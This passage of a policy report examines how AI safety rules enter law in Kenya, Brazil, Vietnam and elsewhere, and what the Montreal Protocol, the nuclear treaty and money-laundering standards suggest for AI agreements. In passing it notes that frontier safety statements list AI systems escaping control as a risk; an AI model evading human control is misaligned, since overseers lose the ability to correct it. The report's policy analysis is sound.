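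An independent test changes nothing by itself, even if it names the models. Amir Banifatemi, responsible-AI chief at the technology company Cognizant, told the New Delhi audience that there is "no penalty of not being safe", so companies leave safety out of their budgets. Government purchasing, the subject of Aneja's project, is one way to create a penalty. A health ministry can refuse to buy a chatbot that fails in its patients' language, though a private clinic could still buy it unless the law prohibits it.

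## How AI safety rules enter national law in developing countries

Kenya has been trying to write a law that would cover private clinics as well as the health ministry. Senator Karen Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill, published in February 2026, would require anyone who deploys AI in health care to assess its risks first. A Senate committee rejected the bill in October. *Kenyan Senate Committee Recommends Shelving AI Bill in Favour of National Policy* (Whitehead, 2026) reported on 4 December that the committee wants the Senate to drop the bill and wait for a national AI policy.

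### Two laws in force and three unfinished attempts

Of the five countries below, only Vietnam and Kazakhstan have AI laws in force.

| Country | Status | Provisions closest to serious safety risks | Who enforces, or would enforce |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vietnam | Passed December 2025, in force since March 2026 | Checks on high-risk systems; reports of serious incidents | Ministry of Science and Technology |
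| Kazakhstan | Signed November 2025, in force since January 2026 | Bans on manipulative systems; risk management by owners | Ministry of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Development |
| Brazil | Passed by the Senate; still in the lower house on 1 October 2026 | Ban on "excessive risk" systems; risk assessment before sale | A national system of regulators |
| Kenya | Committee recommends dropping the bill | Ban on systems that pose severe threats; risk assessment before deployment | A new AI commissioner |
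| Nigeria | Four combined bills, past second reading in December 2024 | Risk assessment and mitigation | Proposals include a new commission |

Vietnam and Kazakhstan have parliaments that rarely defy the government, and both countries gave enforcement to a ministry. Kenya's bill came from a single senator and would have created an independent office. The different outcomes probably reflect how easily each government can pass a law more than how much it worries about AI.

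Brazil's AI bill needs the approval of both houses of Congress. In June 2026 the president of the Chamber of Deputies, Hugo Motta, made a vote conditional on agreement with the Senate, according to Correio do Povo's *Motta descarta votar regulamentação da IA nesta semana*. Congress then postponed the vote until after the October elections, Startupi's *Congresso adia fechamento do Marco Legal e IA habitará no limbo legal* (2026) reported. By then, 37 related proposals had been attached to the bill, according to Senado Notícias' *Descartada em encontro de EUA e China, regulação da IA é analisada* (2026). While Congress waited, the electoral court, which had a clear mandate and a deadline, imposed its own strict requirements for the 2026 campaign.

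Nigeria's status is the hardest to determine. Quick News Africa's *NiDO-Worldwide hails FG's move to establish comprehensive AI legal framework* (2026) reports that a diaspora group praised the government in January 2026 for moving toward a comprehensive AI law. In June, Godwin Agaba Ochube wrote in allAfrica's *Ambition Without Architecture* (2026) that the country still had no binding law specific to AI. In July, a broader digital economy act was a few weeks away, according to the headline of THISDAY's *National Digital Economy and e-Governance Act 2026 Ready in Weeks* (2026). Of the four older bills, the one that Okolo and Raji examined most closely requires risk assessments but doesn't sort systems by level of risk, so a spelling checker and a medical diagnosis tool could face the same duties.

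### What Kenya copied from the EU and what it changed

Kenya's AI bill is the best case for studying how foreign rules enter national law, because several Kenyan lawyers and academics have examined it. The EU's AI Act sorts systems into four risk tiers: unacceptable, high, limited and minimal. Onunga (2026), in *Bridging global and local influences*, found the same four tiers in the Kenyan bill, and Vellum's *Examining Kenya’s Artificial Intelligence Bill Amid Geopolitical Pressure and Regulatory Challenges* notes that the bill names the EU Act.

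The duties inside those tiers differ more. Kenya's high-risk sectors include agriculture, which the EU's list leaves out. Kenya's bill would also require companies whose systems affect jobs to estimate how many people could lose work and help retrain them. Onunga concludes that the bill is neither a direct copy of foreign law nor a home-grown one, which seems right.

The Parliament of Kenya's *Bill Digest* (2026) describes the bill's provisions most relevant to serious safety risks. Deploying a system that poses an unacceptable risk would be a crime, with exceptions listed in regulations. High-risk systems would need cybersecurity protection, and a qualified person would have to be able to override critical decisions. The commissioner could inspect premises, demand information from providers and fine them.

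Kenya's AI bill has no rules for the companies that train foundation models. In *The Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026*, a University of Nairobi briefing, Latif (2026) calls this the bill's most significant structural gap. The EU Act sets separate duties for developers of general-purpose models, including adversarial testing of the riskiest ones and reports of serious incidents. Kenya's drafters left out these duties, which are the part of the Act closest to frontier safety.

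The bill also gives the commissioner a lot of work. The office would classify AI systems by risk, audit them before and after release, keep a public register, investigate complaints, run supervised trials for new products and teach the public about AI in schools. The digest sets no minimum number of staff and leaves their qualifications to later regulations. Funding would come from the National Assembly and from grants, gifts and donations. Latif considers this entirely inadequate and notes that Kenya's central bank spends billions of shillings a year on comparable work in a single sector. Donations could also create a conflict of interest if they came from companies the office was supposed to inspect.

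### Duties without the means to carry them out

Onunga gives the EU's conformity assessment as an example of a rule that is hard to transfer to other countries. The assessment checks that a high-risk system meets the legal requirements before it goes on sale. It requires trained auditors, test facilities and well-funded supervisors, and Kenya has too few of all of them. The EU reduces this burden by letting most developers of high-risk systems assess themselves, but Kenya's bill would have the commissioner's office perform conformity audits. For these checks, the bill would require more of the state than the EU's rules do, even though Kenya has far fewer specialists.

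Kenya's documentation rules would require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to make the systems' decisions traceable and explainable, and to keep records of the training data for five years. A start-up in Nakuru that built a crop-disease adviser on a closed American model would struggle to comply, because it could not see the training data or inspect the model. In the EU, a model's developer must give documentation to the companies that build on it, which helps them meet their own duties. Kenya copied the duties for those companies but left out the requirement for the developer.

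Latif gives a medical example of the same problem. A hospital in Nairobi uses a diagnostic tool whose model comes from the United States and reaches Kenya through a Dutch cloud company. If the tool makes an error that injures a patient, the bill holds the Kenyan company that deployed it responsible, but not the model's developer. The bill also gives the patient no new right to sue for damages. Latif recommends looking to the EU's rules on liability for AI, but the European Commission withdrew the proposed AI Liability Directive in 2025. Countries that copy a foreign framework therefore also have to keep checking whether it has been withdrawn.

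The bill's penalties would have had a similarly uneven effect. The main offenses carried a fine of up to five million shillings, about $39,000, or two years in prison. A frontier developer could easily pay the maximum fine, but a start-up might not survive it. *Senate Committee Rejects AI Bill, Sending It Back to the Drawing Board* (Ngugi, 2026) reports the Senate committee's objection that heavy fines, criminal liability and constant paperwork would push local developers out of the market. This was a fair objection to the bill, but it doesn't apply to all safety rules. A law that put the documentation duty on the foreign developer would cost Kenyan start-ups less than this bill would have.

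Countries with small markets have difficulty making foreign developers comply with their laws. South Korea's AI law covers foreign operators whose services Koreans use, and Vietnam requires foreign suppliers of high-risk systems to name a legal contact in the country. Okolo and Raji report that Chile's bill would also apply to systems run from abroad. A developer that found Kenya's demands too costly could stop selling there. But one that already prepares documentation for European customers could send the same files to Kenya at almost no extra cost, so a demand limited to that documentation has a reasonable chance of being met.

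### The Brussels effect and its limits

EU rules spread beyond Europe in two ways, both called the "Brussels effect". A company may decide that building one product to EU standards is cheaper than making several versions, so customers elsewhere get the EU protections without any law of their own. A foreign legislature may also copy the EU's text.

How much Kenya gains from EU rules depends on whether a company can limit a protection to Europe. A developer can't easily do this with tests for dangerous skills, because a bank in Nairobi rents the same model that was tested to satisfy the EU. But a company can explain a refused loan to a customer in Lyon and not to one in Kisumu, and EU law gives developers no reason to test a model in Kiswahili. Kenya can therefore rely on the EU for some frontier testing but needs its own rules for local harms. This suggests that, for testing, leaving general-purpose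 models out of the bill was less dangerous than Latif implies, though it still leaves Kenyans without documentation or compensation.

Developing countries began copying foreign rules before AI laws existed. About 38 of Africa's 55 countries have data protection laws that cover automated processing, according to Okolo and Raji, who note that the EU's privacy regulation became a model worldwide. Kenya has no AI law and relies largely on its 2019 data protection act, which gives people the right not to be subject to important decisions made by software alone. ODPC's *AI Guidance Note* (2026), from the country's data protection regulator, applies the act's principles to AI systems. A major advantage of this approach is that the regulator already exists. But a privacy law won't help much when an AI system gives a farmer bad advice without using any personal data, and it offers no protection against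 a model that helps someone attack a power grid.

Regional guidance is another route. ASEAN's 2024 guide sorts AI systems into three levels of risk and includes case studies and assessment templates for companies. Vietnam's law also has three levels, though that alone doesn't show that its drafters took them from the guide. Latin American governments adopted all ten of UNESCO's AI principles in their 2023 Santiago Declaration. Even so, the bills in Argentina, Brazil, Chile and Mexico all follow the EU's risk-based approach, probably because drafters need specific clauses and the principles don't provide them.

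### The African Union's risks and the frontier agenda

The African Union's AI strategy, which its Executive Council endorsed in July 2024, gives advice and doesn't bind anyone. According to Okolo and Raji, it highlights four groups of risk:

- environmental risks, such as electronic waste, carbon emissions and data centers that threaten water supplies
- system-level risks, meaning bias, discrimination and misuse of personal data
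- structural risks, including unemployment, gender inequality, unequal access to AI and disputes over intellectual property
- risks to African values, among them misinformation, damage to democracy and the loss of indigenous knowledge

The Seoul ministerial statement and the Norwegian-Finnish Call lead with the risks that AI could help people make chemical and biological weapons and that AI systems could escape control. The African Union's strategy calls for safe and secure AI, but its list of risks has no separate category for either.

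Most items on the African list describe harm that begins where people mine the minerals, host the data centers or use the software. Frontier texts mainly describe harm that begins with a developer or an attacker. An African government can do a lot about the first kind but little, alone, about the second, so its priorities would make sense even if its officials took biological weapons as seriously as officials in London do. The exception is defense against misuse, which every state needs. A Kenyan government committee recently proposed a national framework against AI-enabled cyber threats and deepfakes (Whitehead, 2026, *Kenya Committee Proposes National Framework to Counter AI-Enabled Cyber Threats and Deepfakes*).

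Some rules could cover items on both lists. For example, a law requiring large data centers to report their electricity and water use would address the environmental risks in the strategy and reveal where someone was assembling enough hardware to train a dangerous model. Kenya's bill instead leaves environmental sustainability to ethical guidelines, and Latif complains that it creates no way to enforce them. The bill keeps the structure of the European tiers but reduces the first risk group in the African strategy to advice. This suggests that the EU influenced the bill's wording more than the African Union did.

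### Can one good submission change a law?

Some advisers to these governments argue that outside experts can have unusual influence there. They say that ministries often adopt foreign frameworks with few changes and that few people respond to consultations, so a single well-argued submission can change the result.

The Kenyan record only partly supports the first part, since the drafters copied the structure but rewrote many of the duties. The Senate gave the bill its first reading on 2 April and accepted written submissions by hand or email until 5 May, so an expert anywhere in the world could have commented (Ngugi, 2026, *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens*).

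But good advice can conflict, as it did over the bill's definition of a high-risk system. The law firm Oraro reviewed the bill clause by clause and judged the definition clear. Latif thought nobody could know whether a loan-scoring program would count as high-risk until the commissioner's regulations appeared. Latif has the better argument, because the definition leaves the details to regulations. A Senate clerk with both documents would still have needed expertise to see that, and the clerk couldn't have got that expertise from a submission.

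The bill ultimately failed because of its cost to local companies, and even a perfect clause on frontier models would have failed with the rest of the bill. Outside experts have had no more success writing whole bills. The Robotics Society of Kenya published one in 2023 that would have required licenses for AI and robotics work, and critics said it would hinder innovation. A lone submission has even less chance in Brazil, where 37 other proposals compete for attention.

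The claim is more plausible for the stage before a bill exists. Onunga had warned that legislating too early could fix institutions in place before the government had settled its policy, and recommended finishing Kenya's data governance and AI policies alongside the bill. The committee has now reached a similar conclusion, though this doesn't show that any senator read the article. The committee's conclusion means that Kenya's officials still have to decide what the AI policy will cover, so an argument about incident reports or model documentation could matter more now than it would have in May. Comparing the submissions with successive drafts would test influence much better than the anecdotes advisers usually offer.

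### Whose priorities the advice carries

A serious objection is that when a foreign group can shape a country's law because hardly anyone else responds, its influence depends on local people not taking part. A safety organization in California that writes a clause for Lesotho repeats the exclusion it hopes to end, even if the clause is good. Vellum reports that some people who work on technology policy in Kenya have already criticized the influence of foreign models, notably the EU's risk-based framework.

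The objection is right about method, but it goes too far if it treats strong AI rules as something only foreigners want. According to iAfrica, Kenya's High Court issued an order on 6 February 2026 in response to an urgent petition arguing that the lack of safeguards for high-risk AI threatened privacy and equality. Latif, writing in Nairobi, wants the law to cover the companies that build the largest models, for reasons that include profits leaving the country, values built into models abroad, and errors that hurt patients. A foreign safety researcher might want the same clause because of cyberattacks, and the two could support it together without agreeing on the reason.

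Outside experts can help a country without choosing its priorities. They can correct factual mistakes, for example by telling a ministry that the Council of Europe's AI treaty is open to countries outside Europe. They can also provide evidence and leave the decision to others. Kimaiyo's *Kenya moves towards AI policy as new report shows growing capabilities* describes an AI safety report that reached Kenya's debate with findings but no specific policy recommendations. However, a small ministry may want advice on what to do, which a report of this kind doesn't provide.

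A ministry that asks for draft clauses should get several options, with an estimate of the staff each would need. For Kenya, one option might require only that foreign developers share their existing EU documentation, and another might add audits by a new office. Paid local lawyers should review the options, because they know which regulators' powers already overlap. A foreign expert working from the EU text would probably have missed the conflicts Latif found between the AI commissioner's proposed powers and those of the communications authority, the central bank, and the insurance and capital markets regulators. Latif also found that the bill had no procedure for settling disputes.

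Advisers should also disclose who pays them and publish what they submit, so that Kenyans who disagree can respond. They should expect to help with subjects they didn't choose. For example, the proposed framework against cyber threats and deepfakes is a Kenyan priority backed by a Kenyan committee. People who have studied how AI agents break into computer systems could help with it now, before anyone in Nairobi agrees with their views on frontier models.

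## How the ozone and nuclear treaties won near-universal membership

Kenya's AI bill failed largely because local companies would have had to bear its cost. China and India made a similar objection to the Montreal Protocol, a 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and richer governments responded by offering to pay. The protocol now has 197 member countries, according to the Multilateral Fund, which makes the payments. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968, has 191 members, counting North Korea, which says it has left. Most members promised never to acquire nuclear weapons, in exchange for help with peaceful nuclear technology and a promise of disarmament from the countries that already had nuclear weapons.

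Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh consider the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which combines inspections with technical help, a model for AI. The ozone treaty has the better record, but AI resembles nuclear technology in some of the most important ways.

### Delay, trade limits and a fund

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and related chemicals once cooled refrigerators, propelled aerosol sprays and put the bubbles in foam. They also break down the ozone that shields life from ultraviolet radiation. In 1987, governments agreed to halve their use of CFCs by 1998. In London in June 1990, they replaced that target with a complete phase-out by 2000, according to India Environment Portal's *CFC phaseout timing sparks North South row*. Developing countries got ten extra years to meet each target.

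*Article 5*, published by the Ozone Secretariat, the protocol's administrative office, allowed a delay for developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main controlled chemicals per person per year, provided they stayed under that level during the delay. The limit was high enough that China, with 1.1 billion people, could have used 330,000 tonnes a year, more than a quarter of world use in 1986.

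Article 5 also ties poor countries' duties to the help that rich countries promised. A developing country that has taken every practicable step but can't comply because the promised money or technology didn't arrive can notify the secretariat. The other parties may not start non-compliance proceedings against it until they have met and considered the case.

The trade restrictions are in *Article 4* of the Ozone Secretariat's current text. Parties had to stop importing the main chemicals from non-parties in 1990 and stop exporting to them in 1993. They also had to list products containing the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and stop importing those from non-parties. But they could exempt a non-party from these bans if it met the protocol's limits and supplied the data to prove it.

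These limits could both persuade countries to join and stop factories from moving to countries that hadn't. Brack, who studied the protocol's trade rules, found that the negotiators later disagreed about which purpose had mattered more.

The fund came last. In May 1989, Britain and the United States rejected the idea, saying they preferred existing aid arrangements, according to the Los Angeles Times' *International Climate Fund to Save Ozone Gets Lukewarm Reception*. Both agreed to it thirteen months later. Under *Article 10* in the Ozone Secretariat's text, industrialized countries pay into the fund on top of their other aid, and the fund covers "all agreed incremental costs" of compliance in developing countries.

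Recipients also got a real share of control over the fund. Its first executive committee had seven members from each group of countries. If the parties can't reach consensus on the fund, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes, including a majority in each group. In *Financing environmental policies in the South*, Biermann calls this "an almost revolutionary precedent" in relations between rich and poor countries.

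### Calculating the extra cost

An incremental cost is the extra amount a business spends because of the protocol. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex VIII* lists the categories, which include new equipment, patents, retraining and, for a limited period, higher running costs. Officials also take any savings into account.

Suppose a factory that makes 100,000 refrigerators a year has to switch to a new coolant. The figures below are invented.

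| Item | Amount |
|---|---|
| New equipment | $800,000 |
| Patents and designs | $100,000 |
| Retraining | $50,000 |
| Dearer coolant, at $2 per refrigerator for two years | $400,000 |
| Savings from less waste over the same two years | −$150,000 |
| Incremental cost | $1,200,000 |

The fund would pay the $1.2 million. If the owner also bought a second production line to double the factory's output, the fund wouldn't cover it, because the protocol doesn't require factories to increase production.

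The word "agreed" is open to dispute. Development Alternatives' *The Montreal Protocol the first decade of the first global environmental agreement*, an Indian critique written after that decade, argued that the rules had become so intricate that whole industries got nothing. Its example was small aerosol companies that wanted to switch to flammable hydrocarbons but couldn't afford to meet the safety standards. The fund also struggled to cover the price of technology that foreign companies didn't want to sell.

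### What China and India demanded

China would sign only if an annex addressed the needs of developing countries, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *China, Soviet Union, Japan Drag Feet on Curbs*. Pfluger (2010) recounts in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements* that China also proposed the fund, and wanted industrialized countries to pay for all of it and supply the more expensive substitutes for free.

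India was more concerned with fairness and independence. It thought developed countries should solve the problem, because they had less than a quarter of the world's people but used 88 percent of the CFCs. It also feared depending on foreign companies for substitutes it couldn't make, so it pressed hard for the technology itself.

China and India had a strong position because they could have ruined the ozone treaty. By 1989, China had twelve CFC factories and India had four. According to Pfluger, growth in China, India, Indonesia and Brazil could have doubled CFC production from its 1986 level even if all four had obeyed the original rules.

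Developing countries got most of what they wanted on money and less on technology. After several days of heated talks, industrialized countries promised to take every practicable step to transfer substitutes on fair and favorable terms, a weaker commitment than providing them for free. India's delegate said the original text had discriminated against developing countries and that the new one met many of their concerns, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 2nd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (1990). She and China's delegate said they would recommend joining the protocol.

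Britain offered the ozone fund at least $9 million, rising to $15 million if other major consumers joined. The fund was to have up to $240 million over three years, a quarter of it from the United States, according to the Los Angeles Times' *53 Nations Pledge to Ban Ozone Destroyers by 2000* (1990).

Pfluger concludes that payments and the threat of trade sanctions mattered more to China and India than anything else. His account of their ministries is just as useful for AI policy. China's weak environment agency supported the protocol partly because running the fund's projects would bring it staff, training and authority. India's environment ministry saw only a costly and unpopular job, since two-thirds of the country's users of ozone-depleting chemicals were small or informal businesses that it didn't know how to find.

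### Membership, spending and results

The Montreal Protocol had 60 parties when the London meeting opened, and 100 UN members had not joined. Another 17 countries joined within about a year, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Report of the 3rd Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol*. At a meeting in June 1991, China announced that it would join and the parties raised the fund to $200 million, according to Hansard (1991), the record of the British Parliament. India joined in 1992. Membership became universal in 2009, when Timor-Leste joined.

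The fund was only one reason countries joined. About twenty developing countries, including Brazil, Egypt, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria and Zambia, were already parties when they came to London, before the fund existed. Some may have joined because they expected help or feared the trade limits. The evidence that payment was decisive is much stronger for China and India than for the small states that joined later.

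Governments pledged $5.14 billion to the fund from 1991 to 2025, and it paid out $3.90 billion, according to the Multilateral Fund's *Pioneering environmental change*. By June 2026, it had approved 10,584 projects in 144 countries. Countries that used only small amounts of the chemicals received about 9 percent of the money that the fund divides by type of country. That share suits an ozone fund, since most of the chemicals were elsewhere, but it wouldn't suit a fund meant to help the poorest countries most. The small users still gained something lasting, because the fund also pays for national ozone offices and training customs officers.

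World consumption of ozone-depleting substances fell from about 1.16 million tonnes in 1986 to 282,000 in 1995, with each chemical weighted by the damage it does, according to Down To Earth's *The road ahead*. Most of that fall must have come from rich countries, because the limits for developing countries hadn't started yet. By November 2026, the world had phased out 99.5 percent of these substances, the Ozone Secretariat reports.

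Many manufacturers switched to substitutes called hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which spare the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, the parties agreed in Kigali to cut HFCs as well, and world production and use of them peaked in 2023, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026).

Even this fund has trouble raising money. An expert panel estimated that developing countries would need between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion for 2027–2029, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). In November, the parties settled on $695 million, which is little more than half of the lowest estimate and includes $335 million left over from earlier years. The Ozone Secretariat nevertheless calls the package adequate.

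### The nuclear bargain

The NPT lets the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China, which had all tested a nuclear weapon before 1967, keep their nuclear weapons for the time being. All other members promise not to make or acquire any and accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognizes every member's right to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. In Article VI, all members, including the five, promise to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament.

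The IAEA, founded in 1957, carries out the inspections. Each state declares its nuclear material, and inspectors compare the records with what they find, using seals, cameras and samples. They check whether enough material to make a bomb is missing, an amount the agency sets at eight kilograms for plutonium. If they find a violation, the agency's board can report the state to the UN Security Council.

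Inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) originally focused on sites that states had declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq, a member of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, had been running a secret nuclear weapons program. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which gives inspectors wider access, but each state decides whether to accept it.

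The agency's technical help extends well beyond power stations. It supports radiotherapy for cancer, and in Senegal it helped get rid of tsetse flies by releasing males sterilized with radiation. Member governments pay for most of this through voluntary contributions. States can receive the help without joining the NPT. Pakistan, which has not joined, belongs to the agency and takes part in its technical program. The help therefore gives states less reason to join the NPT than the Montreal Protocol's fund, which serves only parties, gives them to join the Protocol.

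A better reason for many states to join was that their neighbors would give up nuclear weapons too. Even so, membership took decades to become nearly complete. France and China joined only in 1992. India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan have never joined, and all but South Sudan have nuclear weapons, though Israel doesn't confirm it. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later. The ozone treaty could also have failed with only a handful of holdouts, if China and India had been among them.

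### The half of the bargain without a deadline

Non-nuclear states have long complained that the five nuclear powers enforced restraint on others while putting off their own disarmament. The complaint is partly right. None of the five has set a date for giving up its weapons, China is building more, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian arsenals expired in February 2026. But the world's stockpile has fallen from about 70,000 warheads in the mid-1980s to roughly 12,000.

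The text of the NPT made it easy for nuclear powers to delay disarmament, because it set no measurable standard for how quickly they had to negotiate. The rule against diverting plutonium is precise, and inspectors may catch a state that diverts eight kilograms. The non-nuclear states also gave up their best opportunity to apply pressure in 1995, when they agreed to make the treaty permanent after its initial 25-year term, partly in return for a promised ban on nuclear tests. Governments adopted the test ban in 1996, but it has never entered into force.

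A second complaint concerns access to nuclear technology. In 1974, India exploded a nuclear device made with plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Exporting countries then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group and tightened their rules, which many developing countries saw as a retreat from Article IV. In 2008, the group allowed its members to sell civilian nuclear technology to India, which still hadn't joined the NPT. The ozone parties had offered exemptions to outsiders only if they met the same limits as members, but India received its exemption without having to give up its nuclear weapons.

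The deal may still have been a good one for non-nuclear states, because a world with thirty nuclear powers would probably be more dangerous for them too. But their resentment has had practical effects. Brazil's 2008 defense strategy ruled out any further inspection duties until the nuclear powers made progress on disarmament. If an AI safety regime needs stronger checks later, members who feel cheated may not accept them.

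### Five comparisons with AI

| Feature | Ozone chemicals | Nuclear weapons | AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Substitutes | Other chemicals did the same job | An ally's protection, for some states | Tested models can replace untested ones; nothing replaces a banned capability |
| Quantity to control | Tonnes of each chemical | Kilograms of plutonium and enriched uranium | Computing power, an imperfect guide to danger |
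| Producers | Few at first, with more countries able to start | A few states | A few companies for frontier models; far more people can modify open ones |
| Speed of change | Years | Years | Months |
| Is the benefit also the risk? | Mostly not | Yes for some reactors and fuel plants, hardly for medicine | Yes for powerful models and chips, hardly for testing tools |

Pfluger doubts that the ozone treaty is a good template even for other environmental problems, partly because affordable substitutes for CFCs were available. People didn't care which chemicals were in their refrigerators as long as the refrigerators worked. Developer testing is fairly similar. A hospital that wants a chatbot doesn't particularly want an untested one, and accountants could estimate the added cost of testing much as the Multilateral Fund estimates costs. Limits on dangerous development are different because the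 buyer wants the capability that the limit would prevent.

Computing power is the obvious quantity to measure, and it has some of plutonium's advantages, since the chips come mostly from one company and large data centers are hard to hide. But a given number of chips can train a more capable model each year as methods improve, whereas a kilogram of plutonium is as useful for a bomb today as it was in 1970. These improvements are one reason the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets its limit so far below California's threshold.

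Countries in the ozone regime can also independently check each other's reported emissions by sampling the air. At the November 2026 meeting in Kigali, the parties discussed a gap between reported emissions of HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, and the amounts scientists measure in the atmosphere. No similar measurement can detect a dangerous AI model, so AI inspectors would depend more on access to buildings and records, as the IAEA does.

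Having few frontier developers makes an agreement easier to police, but it also weakens most countries' claim to be paid for joining. China and India won a fund because they could have built enough CFC factories to cancel everyone else's cuts. Malaysia or the Gulf states could make a similar threat with data centers. Paraguay and Lesotho can't, so the American and Chinese governments have little self-interested reason to pay for their agreement on frontier testing. Their claim to payment is somewhat stronger for defense against misuse.

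China was outside the ozone treaty in 1990 and asked for money and technology, but in AI it is one of the two countries that others would ask for them.

The pace of AI progress is the biggest obstacle to copying the ozone timetable. At the growth rate in the UN scientific panel's report, the size of the software tasks AI agents can handle would double between 17 and 30 times during a ten-year delay. A long delay could still be reasonable for some duties, such as setting up an audit office in a country with no AI developers, but it would be reckless for securing model weights in a country that hosts copies of frontier models.

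The Montreal Protocol's less famous voting rule would help an AI agreement more. Once a chemical is on the protocol's list, the parties can tighten its limits by a two-thirds vote that binds all of them, without asking each parliament to ratify the change. An AI agreement could adjust testing thresholds the same way. India and the United States would probably object to being bound by a vote they had lost, so this might work only for a narrow list of technical limits.

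Whether a benefit also creates risk depends on what governments share. The ozone fund mostly paid countries to stop using ozone-depleting chemicals, and a new coolant can't be turned back into a CFC. The IAEA's radiotherapy programs are similarly safe, but the Canadian reactor wasn't. In AI, Kiswahili tests and training for hospital security staff carry very little risk. Model weights and large clusters of chips carry much more, and are closer to what many developing countries are asking for.

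Hosted access lies in between, but it leaves a ministry dependent on the developer. India feared a similar dependence on foreign coolants in 1990. An AI agreement would need some protection against such dependence, such as a notice period or a second supplier.

The two kinds of fund also differ in what they pay for. Donors to the ozone fund were buying compliance with a specific duty, which they could measure in tonnes of chemicals phased out. The $3 billion that Guterres wants for AI capacity is less than the ozone fund has paid out, but it comes with no duty attached. That makes the proposed AI fund more attractive to recipients and harder to sell to finance ministers. Ozone donors were also wary of setting an example, and one major contributor said in London that the program should not be a precedent for other issues.

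### The fear that safety will mean exclusion

Pakistan's warning at the Security Council about gatekeeping resembles the old complaint about nuclear technology, that the few countries that already have it call its spread a danger and ask everyone else to accept limits in return for later benefits. Governments that have waited half a century for disarmament under Article VI have good reason to ask when the benefits promised for AI would arrive.

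Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh make a related complaint about "technological blockades", arguing that some countries use export controls to gain a strategic advantage and that the controls haven't stopped AI from spreading. Alibaba and Tencent contributed to their study, and both companies have an obvious interest in American chips. The complaint is still partly fair, because the United States has defended its chip controls mainly as a way to stay ahead of China. When the same government proposes a safety limit on chips, other countries can't easily tell whether its motive is safety or advantage.

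An AI agreement doesn't have to divide countries into two classes, as the NPT does. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban the largest training runs for everyone, including American and Chinese companies. On paper, that is fairer than letting five states keep their nuclear weapons. However, a freeze would leave the leaders with their existing chips, engineers and experience. The parties to the ozone treaty avoided most of this dispute over fairness because they were phasing the chemicals out entirely, as Pfluger points out, and nobody had to decide which country deserved the larger share. Few governments want to eliminate AI, so AI negotiators would have to discuss how much each country is allowed.

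Article 5 of the Montreal Protocol lets a country report that promised help never came, and this clause is probably the best protection against a half-kept bargain. An AI agreement could give the same right to a health ministry that promised to collect incident reports but didn't receive the money for staff. Drafters would have to limit the clause to duties of that kind. If it also covered the security of model weights, a country with a large data center could stop guarding the models stored there because a payment was late.

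## Pressure through market access: money-laundering standards and chip exports

The ozone treaty's trade limits threatened countries that had not joined with lost business. The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), an intergovernmental body that writes standards against money laundering and terrorist financing, has used a similar threat more widely and without a treaty. It has about 40 members, but its standards extend to more than 200 jurisdictions, including territories such as the Cayman Islands.

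In 2023, a group of researchers proposed spreading AI safety rules in much the same way, by restricting trade with countries that don't apply them. The United States has since tried to use its control of advanced chips as leverage, but has repeatedly changed its conditions.

### How 40 members reached 200 jurisdictions

The G7 governments and the European Commission created the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989 with eight other countries, seven of them European. Its standards are 40 recommendations. A government that follows them makes money laundering a crime, requires banks to identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and sets up an office to receive the reports. Almost all countries endorse the recommendations, according to FATF Platform's *FATF explained*.

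Most countries outside the FATF belong to one of nine regional bodies. *Global Network*, published by the Caribbean body, CFATF, explains that these bodies evaluate their own members. The standards are the same everywhere. Officials from other governments visit the country and check whether its laws match the FATF's recommendations and whether those laws have any effect.

The FATF can put a country with serious weaknesses on its "grey list", which means that the country's government has promised to fix them by agreed dates. The "blacklist" is for countries that don't cooperate, and the FATF asks everyone else to take extra precautions in dealing with them. In February 2021, nineteen places were on the grey list and two countries, Iran and North Korea, were on the blacklist.

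A country gets off the grey list by completing its action plan and passing an inspection. Burkina Faso, Mozambique, Nigeria and South Africa came off it in October 2025 (FATF, 2025), and Algeria and Namibia followed in June 2026.

The grey list carries no formal sanctions, but it puts pressure on countries through banks. Once Mozambique is on the list, a bank in Frankfurt that handles euro payments for a bank in Maputo has to spend more on checks and may decide the account is no longer worth keeping. The political scientist Julia Morse calls this "market enforcement".

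### What a place on the grey list costs

Kida and Paetzold (2021), in *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a study for the International Monetary Fund, estimated the cost from quarterly data for 2000 to 2017. Their main sample had 81 countries, mostly emerging and developing ones, and 28 of them had been on the list. A simple before-and-after comparison would be misleading, because a country with weak banks and a falling credit rating might have lost investors anyway. Their model is, in simplified form,

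inflowᵢₜ = α·listedᵢₜ + β·controlsᵢₜ + μᵢ + εᵢₜ

The inflow is the foreign capital entering country *i* in quarter *t*, as a percentage of the country's GDP that quarter. The variable "listed" equals 1 in the quarter of the listing and the three quarters on either side, and 0 otherwise. μᵢ covers the country's permanent features, εᵢₜ is the error, and α is the effect of listing.

Kida and Paetzold had 2,842 possible control variables, from exchange rates to American interest rates. That is too many for an ordinary regression, so they first used lasso, a machine-learning method that keeps the most useful predictors and drops the rest. They ran it once to find what predicts capital inflows and again to find what predicts listing. Then they put every variable that either run had kept into an ordinary regression.

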